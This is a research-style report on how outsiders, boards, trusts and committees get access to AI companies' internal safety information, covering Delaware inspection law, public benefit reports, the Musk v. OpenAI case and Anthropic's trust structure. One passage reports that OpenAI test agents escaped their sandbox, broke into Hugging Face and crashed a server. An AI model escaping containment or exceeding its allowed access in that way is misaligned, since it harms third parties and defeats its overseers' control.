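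Magistrates, whose reports a party can ask a judge to review, have begun to work out what these terms mean. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (2025), Magistrate Wright held that a functional equivalent is a document from which a reasonable person could learn substantially the same things. A need is compelling if the records are pivotal to the stockholder's purpose and the information is not available elsewhere. The stockholder need not name each document by author and date, which an outsider could rarely do. Robert Moran, the former chief executive of Unation, an events platform, obtained nearly everything he asked for, including tax returns and valuation records. But Wright took Moran's allegations as true because Unation never properly defended the case, whereas a large AI company probably would defend itself.

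The Delaware Court of Chancery's *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (2026) better shows what happens when a company fights. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo had agreed to buy Dayforce, a payroll software company, for about $12.3 billion. Dayforce told its stockholders that no executive had discussed a future job with the buyer before the deal was signed. Yet the day after the announcement, its chief executive, David Ossip, posted "This will continue to be fun!!", and the press quoted him as saying that he was not leaving.

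Magistrate Mitchell agreed that the stockholders had a credible basis to investigate, but refused most of what they wanted. Dayforce had already produced 54 documents, including formal board materials, and Mitchell held that these were enough to investigate Ossip's job without emails and other informal communications about it. The stockholders also asked for emails and notes about closed board sessions that had no separate minutes. Mitchell refused because the stockholders had not shown that such records existed or were essential. The stockholders did obtain the financial forecasts that the board had reviewed. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) summarizes *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project*, a December 2025 case about valuing shares in which a magistrate likewise went through the requested records to decide which served the stockholder's purpose.

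The company can also impose reasonable limits on how the stockholder shares and uses the records, and black out passages unrelated to the stockholder's purpose. It may require the stockholder to agree that any later complaint on the subject incorporates all the information in the records, which stops a plaintiff from quoting an alarming slide and leaving out a reassuring one that follows it. An inspection therefore often informs only one investor, who may not be free to tell anyone else. The public usually learns something only if the investor sues and quotes the records in a complaint.

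Directors have a much stronger right. They can examine any corporate record for a purpose reasonably related to their position, and a company that objects must prove that the purpose is improper.

### Asking an AI company for its safety tests

Suppose a listed AI company that is a PBC releases a model after its testers found that it gives real help with making a pathogen. Two former employees tell a newspaper that the directors knew. A shareholder with 50 shares then demands the board minutes and the safety test results.

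In her demand, the stockholder should write that she wants to investigate whether the directors breached their duties, and she should attach the newspaper report. A judge might find that the report provides a credible basis for suspecting a breach, especially if the employees describe a particular meeting. If she writes instead that she wants to know whether the model is dangerous, the company can reply that everyone has that interest, whether or not they own stock. If she merely thinks the release was a bad decision, she will probably get nothing.

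| Record | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the meeting that approved the release | Produced, with unrelated passages blacked out | Board minutes are on the statutory list |
| Slides and test summary that directors received for that vote | Produced | The list includes materials for board actions |
| Test summary that directors received with no decision to make | Uncertain | The list covers only materials connected with an action |
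| Benefit statements from the past three years | Produced | They are communications to stockholders generally |
| Full test results that stayed with the safety team | Refused | They require a compelling need and clear and convincing evidence |
| Messages between testers and the chief executive | Refused | They face the same test, which the *Dayforce* plaintiffs failed |

She would therefore see only the summary of the tests that the managers gave the board. That summary may show that the directors knew of the danger, but an expert could not use it to check whether the testers had measured the danger properly.

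What the stockholder receives depends on how much information reached the directors. She can inspect whatever they receive for a vote, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to keep board papers short, even though § 365(b) protects only informed decisions. If managers released the model without asking the board, there would be no minutes or slides to produce. The stockholder would then have her best argument for seeing the full results, because the information would be unavailable elsewhere. She would still need clear and convincing evidence about documents she had never seen.

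PBC status changes little of this. A stockholder of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, has the same right under § 220 and can generally inspect the records of subsidiaries that Alphabet controls. The benefit statement is the one document in the table that exists only because the company is a PBC, and she should have received it anyway.

PBC status does make it easier for a stockholder to explain the purpose of an investigation. A PBC stockholder can investigate whether the directors ignored the public, because doing so would itself breach the balancing requirement. An Alphabet stockholder would have to connect the danger to the company's own value or to a violation of law. With 50 shares, the PBC stockholder could not sue to enforce the balancing requirement, so the company might argue that her investigation is pointless. That argument should fail. In a 2020 case that Mitchell's *Dayforce*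 report quotes, the Supreme Court said that stockholders need not prove that the wrongdoing they want to investigate is "actionable," or sufficient to support a lawsuit. However, that case did not involve a PBC.

PBC minutes may also become more informative. Since *Drakes Landing*, Greco and Guarnera have advised boards to cover each of the three interests in their minutes, and Glover and Korn warn that the quality of the discussion will matter more than formal mentions. A stockholder who inspects the minutes could at least look for signs of a real discussion, such as a director's question about the test results.

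### Discovery and *Musk v. OpenAI*

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties must give each other relevant evidence. It can include private emails and depositions, in which witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath. Section 220 leaves discovery unaffected, so a stockholder who is suing can use it to obtain records that an inspection would not reach. People who own no stock can use it too, if they have a legal claim of their own. But a judge may dismiss a weak complaint before the case reaches discovery, as Cook did.

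Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a verdict on claims of breach of charitable trust (the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment, neither of which rested on PBC law. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had used the charity to build a business that enriched them. Because Musk sued as a donor, he did not need to own 2% of OpenAI, or any of it. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports.

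The trial took place in a federal court in Oakland, California. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that he had three years to sue and that the jurors found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and dismissed both claims as untimely.

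Nobody has decided whether OpenAI's leaders misused a charity's assets. The verdict form covered only the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He may struggle to win, because when he learned of the plans is a question of fact, and the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

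Musk lost, but the case had already made some of OpenAI's internal history public. In a deposition in October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Court filings also disclosed parts of Brockman's private journal from 2017, in which he wrote about turning the nonprofit into a for-profit company.

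This access came from litigation, not from OpenAI Group's PBC status. A § 220 inspection would not have provided the same access. The memo resembles the board materials on the statutory list, since directors received it shortly before an important decision, but the nonprofit whose board dismissed Altman had no stockholders who could request it. At almost any company, a § 220 inspection would not extend to a personal journal.

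Discovery has its own limits as a way to learn about AI systems. The parties exchange evidence that bears on their dispute, so Musk's lawyers had good reason to ask about promises and money, but much less to ask how recent models had behaved in tests. Judges can also keep trade secrets out of the public record. Few people could afford to sue OpenAI for two years, as Musk did. Someone injured by an AI system would have a better reason to demand the test results, because what the company knew before the release could decide the case.

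## What counts of benefit reports show

In states that follow B Lab's model law and require a public benefit report every year, researchers found that most companies had not published one. There seems to be no similar count for Delaware. Anthropic has published a report, and OpenAI has promised one.

### Counts in states that require publication

In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, the law professor J. Haskell Murray (2015) looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii. These were the only states that had a statute in force early enough and made formation dates freely available. By the time of his search in July 2014, 23 of the companies had closed, merged or become inactive. Murray read every page of the websites of 76 active companies and tried to reach the other 24, which had no website, by email or LinkedIn.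 Only two replied, and both admitted that they had never produced a report. Of the 100 active companies, 8 had a report, while Murray had expected 30 to 60% to have one.

Some managers apparently did not know the rules. One told Murray that her company had no report because it was still "in pilot mode without revenue," but the statutes do not exempt companies without revenue. Most states also set no specific penalty for failing to report.

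Cetindamar (2018), in *Designed by law*, studied 151 companies that became benefit corporations between 2010 and 2012 in about a dozen states. Only 15, or 10%, had posted a report. Cetindamar then emailed the rest, and 19 more sent one. Cetindamar calculates that these 34 companies were 27% of those that could have reported, but the article's table lists only 106 active companies, which would make the share 32%.

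The two studies are not independent, because Murray's four states supply 87 of Cetindamar's 151 companies and both samples date from the summer of 2014. The gap between 8% and 27% probably comes mostly from how each study looked for reports. If a company had a website, Murray looked only there, which is where the law required the report to be. Cetindamar also asked companies for reports they had not posted, and these made up more than half of the total. Some companies may have written theirs after receiving Cetindamar's email. To guard against that in his own study, Murray contacted all his companies within a single week so that word would not spread.

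Many of the existing reports contained little information. Of the 34 that Cetindamar examined, half were five pages or shorter, a quarter offered only general statements, and 14% gave a detailed account with plenty of data. Twenty-three used B Lab's standard, which makes companies easier to compare but reduces much of what they do to a score. A good score does not show that a company delivered the particular benefit its charter promised.

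Counting reports also gives a poor report the same weight as a good one. Cape Commons Brewing, a New York company that had brewed very little beer in 2013, wrote in its report that "we benefited society simply by trying to exist as a company," according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *About Those Ahem Benefit Corporations*. The brewery was candid, though, and it disclosed more than the companies that published no report.

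A much larger study came to a similar result five years after Murray's search. Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, looked for reports on the websites of 1,530 companies identified by B Lab and the state of Minnesota. Most had published none, and many had no website. That makes it less likely that the early figures merely reflected a new law, though new companies with inexperienced managers were joining all the time. The few excellent reports came from companies that had worked on social responsibility before they became benefit corporations, or that had B Lab's certification. (The legal literature also includes Verheyden (2018), in *Public Reporting by Benefit Corporations*, which covers compliance and makes recommendations.)

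### Why these figures do not carry over to Delaware

A California benefit corporation that has a website but no report on it has broken the law, but a Delaware PBC in the same position may have complied fully, because § 366 lets it send the statement only to its stockholders. B Lab's *Benefit Corporations* page calls publication best practice in Delaware, not a duty. Delaware's reporting period is also longer, so a PBC formed there in late 2013 might not have owed its first statement until late 2015, more than a year after Murray's search.

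The Delaware rate could be higher or lower than the rates in these studies. It could be higher because a company with professional investors has lawyers to remind it of the deadline, and because some of Murray's companies were hardly operating. But it could be lower because a Delaware company that forgets its statement is less likely to be caught, since only its stockholders would know. A search of websites can also miss many reports. Cetindamar's emails showed that 19 of the 34 reports were not on the web, even though the law generally required companies to post them.

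Delaware PBCs do not file their statements with the state, so a researcher would have to get them from the companies or their stockholders. Even basic facts about the form are only now emerging, and NYU Law's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) describes its research into how many companies have adopted such forms as novel and preliminary.

Charters are easier to study because companies must file them. Dammann's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) compares the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever been listed, excluding shell companies set up to buy other businesses, with those of ordinary listed companies of similar size. According to his summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024), every PBC then listed was a Delaware company. Some of the charters had several provisions that strengthened the company's commitment to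 its public benefit, and others had none. Use of B Lab's certification also varied. An investor in a listed PBC such as Veeva, Warby Parker or Lemonade therefore cannot assume from its legal form that anyone outside the company has checked its claims.

Lawyers' advice helps explain why the reports differ so much. Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting* recommends that start-ups keep their first reports simple and include only what compliance requires. Mature PBCs often include the statement in a wider report on their social impact. Readers of these wider reports may struggle to tell which passages the statute requires and which are there to make the company look good.

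### Anthropic's public benefit report

Anthropic's charter has named a public benefit since 2021, so § 366 would have required a statement by about 2023 and another by about 2025. The company could lawfully have sent both only to its stockholders. It wrote its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) for the public. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work" and promises a new report every year, twice as often as Delaware requires.

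The company judges itself against five goals, which it calls pillars. The web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* words each one as if it had already happened:

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved, so that developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.
2. Safe practices are universal among AI developers, and the law enforces them.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability, with democracies in the lead.
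4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
5. Everyone shares in AI's benefits.

The first of Section 366's four requirements is a set of objectives. These five goals qualify, but most of them describe the state of the world more than Anthropic's own actions. Amodei acknowledges that the company controls some of the outcomes directly and needs partners for others. Setting goals that depend on others is reasonable, but it makes it hard to establish that the company has failed. If governments pass no AI safety laws next year, Anthropic will have missed part of its second goal without necessarily having done anything wrong.

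The second requirement is standards for measuring progress, and the third is factual information based on those standards. Amodei writes that the report sets out "how we define success," so the company chose its own measures. The several examples in her foreword vary in what they prove. The World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. This is a proper before-and-after comparison, but it measures time saved rather than patients helped.

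In Burkina Faso, a team from the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. According to the dashboards, health workers attended only 1,762 births, although over 6,000 women had visited the clinics for prenatal care. Claude helped reveal a serious problem, but whether care improves will depend on what the team does next. The foreword also credits Claude with finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. A reader would want to know how many of these have been fixed, and how many flaws attackers found using similar models.

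The last requirement is an assessment of the company's success. Anthropic gives each goal two or three pages, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a closing commentary. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so their criticism or praise should count for more than the managers' own, but they are still part of Anthropic's governance.

The statement must also cover the interests of people the company harms, but Amodei's opening examples are all of people Claude helped. They describe what users and partners did with the model, and include no safety test results, incident records, training methods or board papers. Outsiders can get some safety information from Anthropic by other routes, including AI statutes that apply regardless of corporate form.

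Progress toward the fourth and fifth goals also depends partly on more people using AI, which is how Anthropic makes money. A very profitable year could therefore look like a very beneficial one. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Directly relevant measures would include how many releases the company delayed for safety reasons, how long each delay lasted, and how often managers overruled the safety staff.

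### OpenAI's promised report

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised to publish a report every year, and the first was due about October 2026. A limited news search in early December 2026 found no such report, though OpenAI may have published one that attracted no coverage. If the report is late, OpenAI has broken its promise but not necessarily violated § 366, which gives a company that became a PBC in October 2025 until about October 2027 to send its stockholders a statement.

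About a year after OpenAI's restructuring, its critics published *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on subjects that include nonprofit control and AI safety. Its measures are very different from Anthropic's. It counts two directors of the OpenAI Foundation, out of 11, who do not also sit on the company's board, and four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved over roughly two years. Its sources include news reports, OpenAI's announcements and evidence disclosed in Musk's lawsuit.

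The critics chose their measures too, and they had already complained to California's attorney general about the board, so their selection warrants as much caution as a company's. Still, a benefit report could have included both of those counts, and a board choosing its own standards would have little reason to include either.

### Whether reporting disciplines a company

Reporting could change a company's behavior before anyone outside reads the report. Cooley GO advises PBCs to choose their objectives and standards at the outset and to track progress as they track financial performance. It also recommends updating directors on these measures regularly at board meetings. Directors who follow this advice will see figures they might otherwise never have asked for. If an AI company's board decided to measure serious incidents, for example, someone would have to count them and present the total.

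B Lab notes that judges may also look to a company's benefit reports. Directors who have told stockholders that they monitor dangerous test results would find it awkward to argue later that nobody had told them about such results.

A series of public reports is also harder to manipulate than a single one. Murray explains that the model law requires a company to apply its chosen standard consistently each year or explain the change. Delaware has no such rule, so Anthropic could drop an embarrassing measure in 2027 without giving a reason. But Anthropic publishes its reports, so anyone could compare them and ask why the measure was gone.

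In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon describe critics' charge that companies will use the form for "purpose washing," or claiming a social purpose for the sake of public relations. Wilburn and Wilburn found that the best reports came from companies with an earlier commitment to social responsibility. This fits the critics' view better than the opposing one, since it suggests that committed companies write good reports, not that writing reports makes companies committed. It is weak evidence, because a count of reports cannot show what the same companies would have done without a duty to report.

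Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that the leading AI companies resolve any conflict between mission and money in favor of money, whatever their legal structure. A company could answer this argument in its benefit report by describing a decision that cost it a lot of money, in enough detail for an outsider to check. In Anthropic's prospectus, the founders make the right kind of claim when they say the company held back its most capable model, but a reader would need the test results and some record of the board's reasoning to check it.

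The publicity view is therefore more convincing about the information outsiders most want, even if reporting does make some boards more attentive. Murray cites the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that mandatory disclosure rarely works because lawmakers, companies and readers all have to do their parts well. Plenty of capable people, some of them hostile, read what AI developers publish. Delaware's legislature is the weak point because it let boards choose which facts to report.

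Other legislatures specify some of the facts a company must report. New York's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, makes a benefit corporation report what it paid each director and who owns 5% or more of its shares. The model law requires a company to describe any circumstances that hindered it from creating the public benefit. An AI developer subject to that requirement would have to name an obstacle, such as pressure to match a rival's launch, or state publicly that there had been none.

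## How charters and boards decide who sees internal information

Delaware lets a PBC's board decide which facts go into a benefit statement, but a company's charter and contracts can give particular people access to far more information. A separate nonprofit chooses directors at OpenAI, and a separate trust does so at Anthropic. The people who run these bodies can learn things that ordinary stockholders will not see, and some of them can act on what they learn. The public has found out about their work only occasionally, usually because of a lawsuit or a stock market filing.

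### The OpenAI Foundation's hold on the company

The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock in OpenAI Group, called Class N. As long as it does, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records these terms. Delaware's attorney general secured matching ones, according to Delaware News (2025). Microsoft has a large stake but cannot appoint any directors.

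The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or amend its governance guidelines. With narrow exceptions, it needs approval to create new stock that votes on directors. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up the Foundation's Class N stock.

The Foundation also has a right to the company's internal information. The 2025 California agreement provides for a Support and Services Agreement, which requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research, AI models and employees. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Few outsiders have such a broad right. But any arrangement for sharing research must preserve the value of the intellectual property, so the Foundation probably could not publish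 what it received.

The Foundation and the company have nearly all the same directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical at the time. This overlap helps information reach the Foundation, because its directors can use what they learn at company meetings. It helps oversight much less, because a director who has approved a release for the company must judge the same decision again for the Foundation, this time owing duties to the mission and its public beneficiaries. The agreement requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on the two sets of duties.

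It also gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director, besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who serves only on the Foundation's board. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), a critical assessment by lawyers at two advocacy groups, found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named one. *OpenAI Report Card* later counted two Foundation-only directors, which suggests that OpenAI has since done so. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

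### A clause that leaves out the stockholders

OpenAI Group's charter departs from the balancing requirement on one subject, safety and security, where the directors may consider only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The clause relies on § 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change how a board manages the company.

In the earlier example of a new model that gives real help with making a pathogen, most PBC boards could weigh the lost revenue against the danger, but OpenAI's directors could not. They could still argue that falling behind a careless rival would harm OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That mission is broad enough that a director can turn many commercial arguments into arguments about the mission.

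Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security decision. Releasing a model after a worrying test would surely count, but cutting the testing budget or promising a customer a launch date months before the tests begin might not.

It is also unclear which stockholders could sue over a breach. The ownership threshold in § 367 applies to suits to enforce the balancing requirement, and no court has decided whether it also applies to suits to enforce a clause that replaces balancing. The Foundation has a simpler remedy because it can remove the company's directors, but most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board and would have to remove themselves.

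### What the Safety and Security Committee sees and can stop

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require safety measures and can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. The 2025 California agreement also calls for a contract that gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the board regularly receives, plus any other information it gets about safety and security. He comes closest of anyone at OpenAI to having independence, information and power.

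Kolter's automatic right, like a stockholder's inspection right under § 220, covers only what reaches the board. He does not see a test result that stays with the safety team unless he asks for it. His testimony at the Musk trial suggests that the committee does ask. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He recalled no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee can slow a release. Outsiders know about the delays only because Musk sued, and they still do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the tests had found.

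The committee's part in OpenAI's worst known incident is less clear. In July 2026, the company disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

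Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of this before the break-in. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, because the agents did the damage during testing. But its remit also covers model development, so it could have stepped in if it had known.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization." The critics take this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see oversight as the Foundation's job. Taylor was answering a question about safety research staff, so his words may not show this. Even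 so, a committee without staff must rely on the company to explain the company's test results.

Outsiders cannot check the committee's exact powers because OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right, the Support and Services Agreement, or the 2024 board resolution that set the committee's authority. The company reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and its filing could make some of these documents public, as Anthropic's filing did for some of its own.

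### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Until October 2026, outsiders knew little about the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Early that month, loops (2026) examined the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found references to agreements that outsiders could not read. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, reported on 22 October that the Trust's terms were still secret. Anthropic filed its registration statement four days later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the trust and founder agreements among the statement's 33 exhibits. Securities law led to the disclosure of these agreements, which PBC status had not done in five years.

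Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company, which holds one share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
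| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which holds one share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

(Class N at Anthropic has almost nothing in common with Class N at OpenAI, which controls the company.)

The Trust's share lets it choose four of the seven directors, and the founders' share decides who fills the other three seats. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if no majority of the seven founders agrees, their share follows the split among the Class A votes. The founders' share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no end date.

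Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The Trust is unusual. Its trustees are the only people with power over the board who gain nothing from a profitable release. The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

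In late October, the Trust had four trustees and a vacancy:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had just joined.

None of the trustees made a career in AI. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems reasonable if the Trust's job is to pick sensible directors, but more worrying if trustees have to judge for themselves whether a test result is alarming.

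The Trust had not used all of its power either. One of its four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so it had chosen three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke any tie.

### Who can overrule the Trust

The Trust freely chooses only three of its four directors. For the fourth, the "designated" director, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and put the matter to a vote of employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes the procedure. The founders also choose three directors, so the designated director could cast the deciding vote.

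Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the Trust. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies that someone controls. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board, so Amodei can serve on the committee.

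The employees might be good judges in such a dispute. They know far more about the models than the trustees do, and an employee who leaves for a rival loses the Class E stock. But many also own ordinary shares, and all of them work for the founders.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the arrangement in 2023, explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the company's outside counsel, presented this as a safeguard for stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders did not know how large the supermajority had to be, so they could not tell whether the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

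The balance may since have moved toward insiders. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the independent trustees are supposed to watch largely the same people who can override them.

Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. On those terms, members of the public could not enforce the agreement, even though the Trust exists to help humanity. They cannot enforce the balancing requirement either.

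### What the trustees learn

The registration statement gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They work mainly by choosing directors and offering advice, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees therefore need enough information to judge whether a director is doing the job well.

Before the listing, the charter required Anthropic to warn the Trust before taking certain actions. loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The trustees would learn about a major deal from such warnings, but not about a bad test result.

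Anthropic promised more access in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for testing and releasing models. Before going ahead with a model that needed a full risk assessment, managers would share with the board and the Trust their decision and the report behind it, which is the kind of document outsiders most want. However, Anthropic can rewrite this policy, whereas Kolter's right to board papers is part of an agreement with a state.

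The directors the Trust appoints have the strongest right of all, a Delaware director's right to inspect company records. Two of them, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. They could ask for the full results behind a summary, but their duties ordinarily include keeping the company's secrets, so they are not free to publish those results.

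The trustees regularly address the public only in their commentary at the end of Anthropic's yearly benefit report. The commentary would be much more useful if they described in it a disagreement with management and how it ended.

### xAI and Alphabet

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that the company had dropped that status by 9 May 2024. It had not announced the change, and O'Brien and Beaty still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation in May 2025. A company must file such a change with the state, so anyone could have found it, but apparently few people looked. The records did not include xAI's reasons for the change or the names of anyone who had argued against it.

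The OpenAI Foundation would have to approve any change to the public benefit in OpenAI Group's charter, and it would have to notify California's attorney general before doing so.

Alphabet's charter names no public benefit, and no outside body appoints its directors. Google DeepMind's stated mission, as Lévesque notes, is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but the mission is not binding. Alphabet's directors have the same legal right as Anthropic's to see a safety test, but different people can remove them. An Alphabet director who delayed a Gemini release for the public's benefit would answer only to stockholders, while a Trust-appointed director at Anthropic would answer to people who own no part of the company.

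### The case for independent insiders

Some internal information should not be public. A detailed account of how a model helped testers with a pathogen could help someone make one, and a list of unfixed security flaws is useful to attackers. If outsiders cannot see this information, someone inside has to assess it on the public's behalf, and that person should not profit from what they conclude.

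The PBC form allows directors to favor the public but leaves their election to stockholders, who can replace directors they find too generous to the public. Anthropic says it designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit and mission when their decisions will have effects far beyond the company. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can keep a director whom investors would like to remove.

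Independent insiders can also act before a model is released. A stockholder might sue a year after a dangerous release, and would probably lose. Kolter's committee could delay a model without a lawsuit, sometimes just by asking for more data. On present evidence, the committee has had more effect on releases than the balancing requirement, which no plaintiff has yet used to change a release.

### Does money win anyway?

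Lévesque doubts that corporate structure makes much difference. Her report for the AI Now Institute compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have three different structures, and she finds that they behave similarly when profit and mission conflict. She argues that AI costs so much to build that a developer must keep its investors happy. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

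Anthropic's contracts can create such pressure without a vote. According to Rijo, they let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted from the public version. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. If Anthropic delayed a model for six months, it might miss a revenue target, and the trustees could do nothing about that. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) also expected the listing to put growing pressure on the structure.

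Lévesque's conclusion is too strong if she means that financial interests always prevail. OpenAI's committee did delay models, and Anthropic's founders say their company held one back. Neither company has revealed what it gave up by waiting, so these concessions may have been small. It is also hard to separate the effects of corporate structure from those of competition in her comparison, because the three companies are racing each other. A developer with excellent governance might still hurry if it expected a rival to release first. In that case, a rule binding all three companies would help more than a better charter at one.

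Anthropic's reply is mostly in its registration statement, which describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." On this view, founders who control the votes can resist investors who want faster profits. This addresses concerns about stockholders, but not about lenders, suppliers, or founders who come to want the profits themselves. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on the arrangement.

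### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his coauthor Idan Reiter have nearly the opposite worry, that mission guardians may be too strong. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and interviews Fried. Fried and Reiter define "Ben & Jerry's risk" as the risk that guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission.

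When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several states sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though other things surely affected the share price too. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, so the directors' decision led to the result they had wanted to prevent.

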